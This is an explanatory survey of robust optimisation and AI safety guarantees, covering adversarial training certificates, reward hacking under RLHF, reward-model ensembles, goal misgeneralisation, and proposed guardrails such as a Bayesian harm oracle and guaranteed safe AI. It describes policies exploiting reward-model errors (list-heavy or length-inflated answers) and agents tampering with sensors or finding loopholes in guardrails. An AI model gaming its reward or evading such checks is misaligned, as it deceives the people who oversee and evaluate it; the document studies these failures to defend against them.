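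More powerful models may not help. In a case study of gene activity, *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that predictors carried over to some new biological contexts but failed sharply over time, when the relation between features and labels had changed. Neither a larger model nor better features fixed this. New data can help. The commentary *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a deployed system whose accuracy fell substantially when the inputs and their relation to the outcome both changed. Its developers could still see the data it received in use, so they redesigned it to update continually, but the commentary notes that developers often lack this access.

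### Adversarial training and small changes to an input

Researchers who work with images often worry about a different kind of change, in which someone deliberately alters an input so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training treats this as a robust optimisation problem with a separate uncertainty set around each training input $x_i$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in\mathcal B(x_i,\varepsilon)}\ \ell(\theta;x',y_i).$$

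Here $\mathcal B(x_i,\varepsilon)$ contains every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes. This is also a form of DRO, with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution reachable by moving each training example at most $\varepsilon$.

Robust training usually finds only an approximate worst case, so a certificate needs a separate proof for the finished classifier. One simple proof uses the gap between the scores of the chosen label and the runner-up. If the gap is $m$ and can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, then no change to the input smaller than $m/L$ can alter the answer. This proof covers only changes that are small in the chosen measure of distance, and it doesn't show that the answer is right.

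The choice of distance can matter a great deal, even for a linear classifier. Suppose an input has one strong feature, equal to 1 for one label and $-1$ for the other, and 100 weak features, each equal to 0.2 or $-0.2$ in the same way. The classifier predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$. One adversary may change every feature by up to a fixed amount, while another may change the features in any way that keeps the square root of the sum of squared changes within a fixed limit.

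| Classifier | Tolerated change to every feature | Tolerated total length |
|---|---|---|
| Best against changes to every feature: uses only the strong feature | 1 | 1 |
| Best against changes of limited total length: also gives each weak feature a weight of 0.2 | 0.24 | 2.24 |

The first classifier is always right if no feature changes by more than 0.5, but changing every feature by 0.5 can make the second classifier wrong on every input. Under a change of total length 1.5, the second classifier is always right and the first can be wrong on every input. Both classifiers have valid certificates, but neither certificate gives useful protection against the other kind of change.

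In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for this weakness in image classifiers. They built a test that alters photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, in several ways, four of them new. The defences of the time gave little robustness against kinds of alteration that were absent from training, and the usual test, which limits the change to each pixel, measured robustness only narrowly. Those classifiers are now old, but the mathematical limit on what a certificate covers has not changed.

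### Too small or the wrong shape?

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose set of possible changes strictly contains the set used in training. This covers two problems. If the classifier was trained against changes of up to 0.02 per pixel and the actual changes reach 0.03, the set was too small, and a larger $\varepsilon$ may fix it. If the image has moved sideways by one pixel, the set probably had the wrong shape.

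A larger radius won't help, because the guarantee becomes useless long before the set includes a one-pixel shift that most people would hardly notice. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so the set contains the moved image only if $\varepsilon$ is 1. But at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the set around every image already contains the same uniform grey picture. The classifier can give that picture only one label, so it can't be certified as correct on images with any other label.

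An engineer can therefore tell whether a set is too small or has the wrong shape by raising the radius until the set includes the change in question, then checking the certified value. If the value is still acceptable, the original set was too small. If the value is useless, or if no radius is large enough (as with a KL set and an unrecorded outcome), the set has the wrong shape. The income classifier had a different problem. Its set included the new state, but also so many other possibilities that the robust choice was no better than the ordinary one.

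Wasserstein sets can include any shift if the radius is large enough, but they protect in every direction at once. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) raises the concern that they may not guard against the right family of distributions and may lead to overly conservative decisions. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, work out the trade-off. Let $s$ be the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, their bound on a DRO decision's excess loss in the new conditions contains the term

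$$L\cdot\max(0,\,s-r)$$

plus a penalty that grows with the radius $r$ and an error that doesn't depend on it. Ordinary training has no penalty but pays for the whole distance, $Ls$. Raising the radius reduces the first term until the set reaches the new distribution, and after that only the penalty grows.

They then compare DRO with robust satisficing for a planner who has partial knowledge of a shift. Their bounds favour DRO when the planner knows how far the distribution will move but not in which direction, because the planner can set the radius to that distance. Robust satisficing can do better when the planner knows the direction but seriously underestimates the distance. Simulations of a newsvendor with two products showed the same pattern. Both results compare upper bounds under particular ways of setting the radius and the target, so they don't prove that one method always performs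 better. Neither result helps a planner who knows nothing about the shift.

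## Can worst-case training protect against a wrong reward model?

When developers train a language model on human feedback, the training itself causes a shift in the data, because it moves the model's answers away from the ones that people judged. With classifiers, the shift usually has causes outside the training.

### A simulator of human judgement

People can't read every answer that a language model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore replace most human judgements with predictions:

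1. The language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer an answer with a lead of $d$ points with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which is 73% for one point and 95% for three.
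3. Developers train the language model, now the policy $\pi$, to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reward model simulates human judgement, and a policy can exploit its errors to earn higher scores without giving people better answers, which is called reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as decision-making under misspecification. It points out that a reward model has to be reliable on the answers the policy will produce as it is optimised, not only on those that people have already compared.

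Even a simple form of optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner among 16 answers then scores about 2.5 on average, and half of that is error, which is another case of the optimiser's curse. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it can teach the policy to write answers that the reference model almost never wrote and that nobody judged.

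### How much does the penalty for moving away protect?

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study when this works by treating the score as true utility plus an error. If the two are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are not very rare, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the reference model.

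For example, suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. If a policy shifts so that 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000, its average score rises by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. It could get the same gain from errors above a million in one answer in 100,000, at a divergence of only 0.00015 and with nearly all its answers unchanged. If scores were normal with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

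Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of true utility, and Kwa and colleagues think that condition fails in practice.

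A different penalty gives a bound without independence. Rescale the score and the true reward so that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference model's answers, and let $c$ be their correlation there. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that a policy with average score $m$ has an average true reward of at least

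$$c\,m-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the policy's divergence from the reference model, with $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$.

The proof splits the true reward into $c$ times the score plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score. The policy reweights the reference model's answers, and the part of this reweighting that follows the score accounts for $m^2$ of the divergence $\chi^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rest of the reweighting can lower the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$.

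The table applies the bound to best-of-$n$ sampling for a single prompt, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | True reward if errors are independent and normal | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.66 | −0.33 |

The guarantee is strongest when choosing from around four answers. With 32, picking the highest-scoring answer can be worse than picking one at random, even if the true reward has a correlation of 0.8 with the score. This can happen if the very highest-scoring answers are bad.

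An earlier method, ORPO, subtracts a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the score. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead maximise the exact worst case over every reward with the given correlation, and report better worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments. Their guarantee fails if the true correlation is lower than assumed, or if the policy takes actions that the reference policy never takes, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward for those actions. But developers can at least estimate the correlation $c$ from the right distribution, by asking people to rate a sample of the reference model's answers.

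### The lowest score in an ensemble

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of an answer:

- the mean;
- the minimum;
- the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores.

If at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate an answer, the ensemble's lowest score for that answer is no higher than the true reward. If this holds for every answer the policy gives, the policy's average true reward is at least the average of these lowest scores. The mean score has no such guarantee, because one member's large overestimate can raise it above the true reward.

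The guarantee requires all the members' scores to have the same zero point. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to one member's scores for every answer to a prompt changes none of its predictions but may change which member gives the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, deal with this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

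The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary reweight the members and pay a KL penalty for doing so. The resulting score is

$$-\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{-r_i/\lambda}\Big),$$

which is Hansen and Sargent's formula from economics. (Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the adversary's KL penalty.) A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the score is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$.

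Suppose eight members give an answer 2 points and two give it −2. The mean is 1.2. With $\lambda=0.25$, the exact formula gives −1.6, but the variance approximation gives −3.9, lower than any member's score. If all ten members wrongly give the answer 2 points, every version of the formula gives 2. Hahami and colleagues point out in their discussion that the robust score is only as informative as the distribution of rewards behind it.

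*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* replaces the fixed list of members with a search. The method (2024) trains the policy against an adversarial reward model that lowers the policy's advantage over a baseline but pays for fitting the human choices badly. If $\mathcal L(r)$ is the loss on those choices and $\eta$ sets the balance, the policy maximises

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y_\pi)-r(x,y_{\text{base}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

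If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, the minimum over $\mathcal R$ is a lower bound on the value of the expression under the true reward. The adversary can then find errors that five trained models share, as long as the human choices don't rule those errors out. It can't find errors in the choices themselves, such as a general tendency to prefer confident answers to correct ones.

### What happened when researchers tried ensembles?

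The two 2023 ensemble papers reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues followed a design by Leo Gao and co-authors in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers for about 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they then flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

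In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance prevented the gold score from falling as optimisation continued, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced performance.

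Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each one into five reward models per task. The reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. They disagreed much more about the answers that optimisation produced, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

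The team used the largest reward models to choose among summaries of online posts. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the errors of the reward models being tested. A separate language model, used as a second judge, detected more reward hacking.

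The ensembles did not prevent several obvious hacks. About 8% of the helpful-assistant answers that people compared were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

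The gold-model experiments probably made ensembles look better than they are. Random label noise affects differently seeded models in partly different ways, so combining the models can reduce its effect. If the gold model scored long answers too highly, extra length would also have counted as real quality.

### Do newer models share fewer errors?

These reward models are now old and small, but recent work supports the worry about shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answer a question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it could weaken panels of model judges. Both papers studied question answering, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

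Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what shared errors do to an ensemble. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$v=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}J\,\rho\Big),$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. For errors with normal-like tails, they prove that the winner among $n$ answers is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant bias for the prompt. With $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and 32 answers, this limit is 2.6 for one judge and 2.0 for five, and no number of judges can bring it below 1.86.

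Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal the shared part of their errors. If every judge adds a point for length, their scores are exactly what they would be if length were worth a point. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these two cases from the scores alone. Developers need outside evidence, such as a maths problem with a known answer.

In one such test, five judges chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school maths problems. The small language model that wrote the attempts was right about 3% of the time. Choosing by the five judges' mean score picked a correct attempt for 10% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate data. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. On average across the judges, using five instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced overrating. Neither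 the minimum nor any other cautious rule did clearly better than the mean.

This result agrees with the earlier finding that ensembles help but don't solve the problem, though it covers only one task and one weak generator. Afrin and Shihab also computed a certificate from 80 pairs of attempts. It was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

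### Robust training on the preferences themselves

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. The best policy for the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the policy implies a reward of

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

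DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until the model predicts the human choices well. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimises the worst-case prediction loss over a Wasserstein or KL set of distributions around the recorded comparisons.

If the true distribution of comparisons lies in the set, the certified value is an upper bound on the average prediction loss. A wrong prediction has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so a certified loss of 0.2 means that the policy's implied reward ranks at most 29% of pairs wrongly. This doesn't bound the true reward, because the pairs contain answers written before training and the new policy may produce answers unlike any of them.

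Xu and colleagues also prove that their estimated parameters approach the ideal robust ones at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The rate for ordinary DPO is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the error may therefore take 16 times as much data with their method, instead of 4 times as much with ordinary DPO. The proof assumes a simple class of policies with known features.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a small model trained mostly on a preference for fearful text kept its performance better under the robust methods as the test preference moved towards anger. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the score on a test of following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, and on a maths test from 0.03 to as much as 0.24, but the score on a test of multi-step reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. These results suggest the methods give some protection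 when preferences change, but the study leaves reward hacking to future work.

Related methods differ in what the adversary can change. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the adversary can change the mix of prompts. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it can change only the probability that people prefer one answer to another. *TPO* (2026) combines shifts in groups, prompts and preferences, and reports that no earlier method had done so.

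An adversary that changes preferences can represent a bias shared by all the human judges, but guarding against that bias can also make the policy ignore correct preferences. Suppose people choose a confident answer over a careful one 70% of the time, but would do so only 45% of the time if they checked the facts. The adversary's set must allow errors of 25 percentage points to include the 45% rate. The best worst-case prediction for this pair is then 50%, so the policy learns no preference between the two answers. It also learns nothing from any other pair on which people split 70 to 30, even if they were right about it.

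### A goal that the training environments leave ambiguous

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, if another goal earns almost the same reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study it with a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs to that corner does nearly as well as one that looks for the cheese.

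*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximise average reward can fail here. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes, always running to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this policy, which fails whenever users put the cheese somewhere else. The theorem does not show that training will produce this policy.

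Training for minimax regret prevents this. It minimises a policy's largest shortfall against the best policy for each environment. If the policy can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, the trained policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and therefore on average over any mix of mazes. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze with reachable cheese outside the corner, so training can't produce that policy.

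Maximising the worst-case reward would not work as well. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy earns zero there, so all policies have the same worst case. Their regret in that maze is also zero, so a search for high regret does not select it.

In practice, an algorithm looks for mazes with high regret while the policy trains. One method, PLR, samples new mazes, estimates the policy's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for training. Another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the mazes it has kept. The usual estimate of regret in a maze is the highest reward any earlier version of the policy earned there minus the current policy's average reward.

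Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods on two tasks in which a mouse looks for cheese and one in which it collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of training environments that separate the true goal from the wrong one. Domain randomisation, which optimises average performance, learned the wrong goal on two tasks until that share reached about 10%, and on the third until it reached about 1%. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%. ACCEL did so on all three tasks even at 0.001%, but only when the experimenters computed the exact regret for it.

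With the usual estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on the keys task. If the mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, its highest reward so far and its current reward are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 1. High rewards were similarly hard to reach by chance in environments with few chests, so the algorithm tended to pass over the environments most needed for training.

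The theorem also covers only environments that the adversary can choose. When no training maze separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. The designers needed a maze generator that could expose a wrong goal, even if they didn't know which one the mouse might learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in these rare environments, where a learned reward model is most likely to be wrong. If the reward model rewards the mouse for reaching the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the corner-running policy has no regret under that model, so the adversary would gain nothing by moving the cheese.

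## Do the guarantees proposed for advanced AI allow for a wrong world model?

AI-safety researchers also want guarantees for systems far more capable than the simulated mouse, in situations no designer has listed in advance. They have proposed a pessimistic agent, a Bayesian oracle, "guaranteed safe AI" and infra-Bayesianism, and each depends on a different assumption about how the real world relates to its models.

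### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an ideal reinforcement learner that gives a probability to every world model in a very large class and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total, such as 95%.
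2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.
3. It decides whether to let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action instead.

The agent defers to the mentor when a rough estimate of what the mentor would earn is well above the agent's own worst-case value, or when that worst-case value is zero. Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent would have little reason to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would and that its chance of deferring falls to zero.

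Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $E$ an event such as a chemical leak. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true world in which all rewards become zero forever once $E$ happens, and let $w(\mu_E)$ be the probability that the agent gives this copy at the start. Then

$$\mathbb P\big[\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big]\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

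Nobody has to define $E$ for the agent, or even be able to recognise it. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ predict the same observations, so data can't distinguish them. As long as the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its models, any policy that would cause $E$ now has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

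### Where the proof needs the true model

The remaining step is to show that $\mu_E$ rarely drops off the list. Let $w(\nu)$ be the agent's current probability for model $\nu$, and let $\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$ be its overall probability for the next observation $x$. Bayes' rule changes the weight on the true model to $w(\mu)\,\mu(x)/\xi(x)$. Averaging the inverse of this new weight over what the world actually produces gives

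$$\sum_{x:\,\mu(x)>0}\mu(x)\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{w(\mu)\,\mu(x)}\ \le\ \frac1{w(\mu)}.$$

The two copies of $\mu(x)$ cancel because the observations come from the same $\mu$ whose weight the agent is tracking. The inverse weight therefore never rises on average, and a positive quantity with this property has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value. So the weight on the truth has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. The weight on $\mu_E$ stays in a fixed ratio to it until $E$ happens, which gives the theorem.

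If the observations come from some other distribution, the terms do not cancel. The average inverse weight of any given model can then grow at every step, and a model that would have predicted the disaster can drop off the list permanently.

Even when the assumption holds, the required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. That helps, but it can't change the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to $\mu$, because the two make the same predictions.

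Cohen and Hutter argue that realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, is "innocuous" if the class of hypotheses contains every computable world model, but nobody can run an agent that uses such a class. A practical agent has to use a smaller one, and Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why that is a problem in a world with other capable agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other uses a strategy from some class. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may itself fall outside it, and if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. Realisability works only if the agent can represent its whole environment, including any other agents as powerful as itself.

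### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same inequality to build a guardrail. Their oracle checks each action that another system proposes and blocks it if the chance of harm might be too high.

The oracle ranks its theories of the world by probability. It keeps a theory if that theory's probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest that any kept theory gives. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the starting probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs.

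With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight on the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value, so the theory stays on the list. The rest is the coverage argument for an ordinary uncertainty set, with Bayes' rule choosing the set. (Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent samples, which uses a single theory instead of a list. It holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't say how much is enough.)

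Suppose the oracle has to judge whether opening a valve would cause an explosion, and its only evidence is a gauge that reads high on half of all days.

| | Gauge reads high | Chance that opening the valve causes an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 60% |
| Theory A | 40% | 1% |
| Theory B | 70% | 60% |

Theory B is right about the explosion, but theory A is closer to the truth about the gauge. With equal starting weights, $\delta=5\%$ and $\alpha$ just under 0.025, theory B typically leaves the list after about 55 days. The oracle then reports a 1% chance of an explosion. If theory B had also been right about the gauge, its chance of ever leaving the list would have been at most 5%.

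Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered, their convergence result for independent data still holds for the theories closest to the truth. Those may be the wrong theories for the decision at hand, as with the newsvendor's two wrong models.

They also consider a subtler error, in which one theory correctly describes harm and another describes only what a sensor records as harm. The two agree while the sensor works, so data from that period cannot show which is correct. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both probably stay on the list until the sensor first fails. The oracle can therefore block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the correct theory counts tampering as harmful. Averaging over theories would protect less if the correct one started with a low weight.

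In a simulated test, an agent played a slot machine with ten arms that exploded if a payout was too high. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determined the average payouts, so the oracle had 1,024 theories with equal starting weights. The theorem gives a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, which prevented most explosions but also most of the reward. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, it did roughly as well as a guardrail that used the average probability of harm. The guardrail was therefore probably most useful at settings where the theorem gives no guarantee. One of the 1,024 theories was always true, so the test provides no evidence about how the guardrail performs when the world model is wrong.

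The experiment also shows that a limit on each action can permit a lot of harm in total. If every action has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%, even if the oracle knows the true probabilities.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on whether a "Scientist AI" could be a safer path than superintelligent agents, cites this work. Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to compute the probabilities efficiently and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in an approximate oracle. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, so that the set of theories need not include one that is right about everything.

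### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture rather than a particular algorithm. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability of failure under that model.

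The proposed guarantees do not rest on a single theorem, and their definition includes the assumption about the truth. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of allowing too much. If it leaves out an effect, the system may be unsafe even when the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine.

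Critics can object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon=0.1\%$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is 37%. A bound of 99% would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in 100,000.

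Someone also has to set the value of $\epsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues warn against relying on tests alone, because a car that has driven a million miles safely may become less safe once human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. An estimate of $\epsilon$ from past data has the same weakness.

A model can also describe people by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier can check all of them. For instance, a warehouse robot's model might let a person walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second. The proof would then cover people whose movements nobody can predict, but not someone on a skateboard going faster than that. Raising the limit to 10 metres a second would include the skateboarder, but might leave the robot unable to move whenever anyone was nearby.

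Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must model the world well, so good models must be possible. This gives only limited support to safety proofs, because a proof has to cover every situation that the system might cause. A plan needs an accurate model only of the situations it passes through, and the planner can correct mistakes along the way.

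Their most general point is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can inspect written assumptions and monitor them while the system runs. A monitor would detect the cart's motor delay on the first command, when the cart failed to move. It would be less useful for brakes that fail only in an emergency, because it would not detect the error until the crash.

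Dalrymple led a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA now lists the part meant to support a general-purpose system as cancelled. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the machine-learning capabilities that part needed to arrive soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become its technical adviser. His stated reason for the change is unrelated to wrong world models, but software is probably an easier place to start, since engineers can inspect much of the relevant "world" as code.

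### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In a guaranteed-safe design, the model of people can be a set of behaviours, but somebody has to specify that set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel study how an agent could learn such sets from experience, in a research programme called infra-Bayesianism. Their hypotheses give a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes for each action, called a credal set, instead of the single distribution an ordinary hypothesis gives. They do not specify which distribution in the set applies on any occasion.

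Suppose a delivery robot chooses each day between a corridor and a lift, both full of people. The people's behaviour follows no stable pattern and may depend on what the robot did before. The robot considers two hypotheses about its chance of delivering a parcel.

| | Corridor | Lift | Best guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | At least 70% | At least 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis B | At least 20% | At least 60% | 60% |

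Under hypothesis A, the corridor's chance of success could be 70% today and 95% tomorrow, for any reason or none.

Over 10,000 days, the robot can use the corridor until its successes fall more than 152 short of 70% of the days so far, then switch to the lift for good. If hypothesis A is true, the chance that bad luck ever triggers the switch is below 1%, by a standard inequality that holds even when each day's chance of success depends on the past. If hypothesis B is true, the robot is at most 153 deliveries short of a 70% success rate when it switches, and it can then expect to succeed at least 60% of the time. In both cases, its expected success rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points below the guaranteed figure, even though it never learned to predict anyone's behaviour.

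The guarantee still requires at least one of the hypotheses to be true. If people start blocking the lift as well, both hypotheses may be false, and the guarantee would no longer hold. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true but guarantees nothing, so the guarantee is only as strong as the strongest true hypothesis in the class. The guarantee also doesn't ensure the best available result. If the corridor works 75% of the time and the lift 95%, the robot may never find out that the lift is better.

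### How fast can an agent learn such a hypothesis?

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove general versions of this result. They measure regret as the total shortfall against the best guaranteed value of a true hypothesis. They don't compare the agent with the best action for the real environment, because regret measured that way unavoidably grows exponentially with episode length in some sequential problems.

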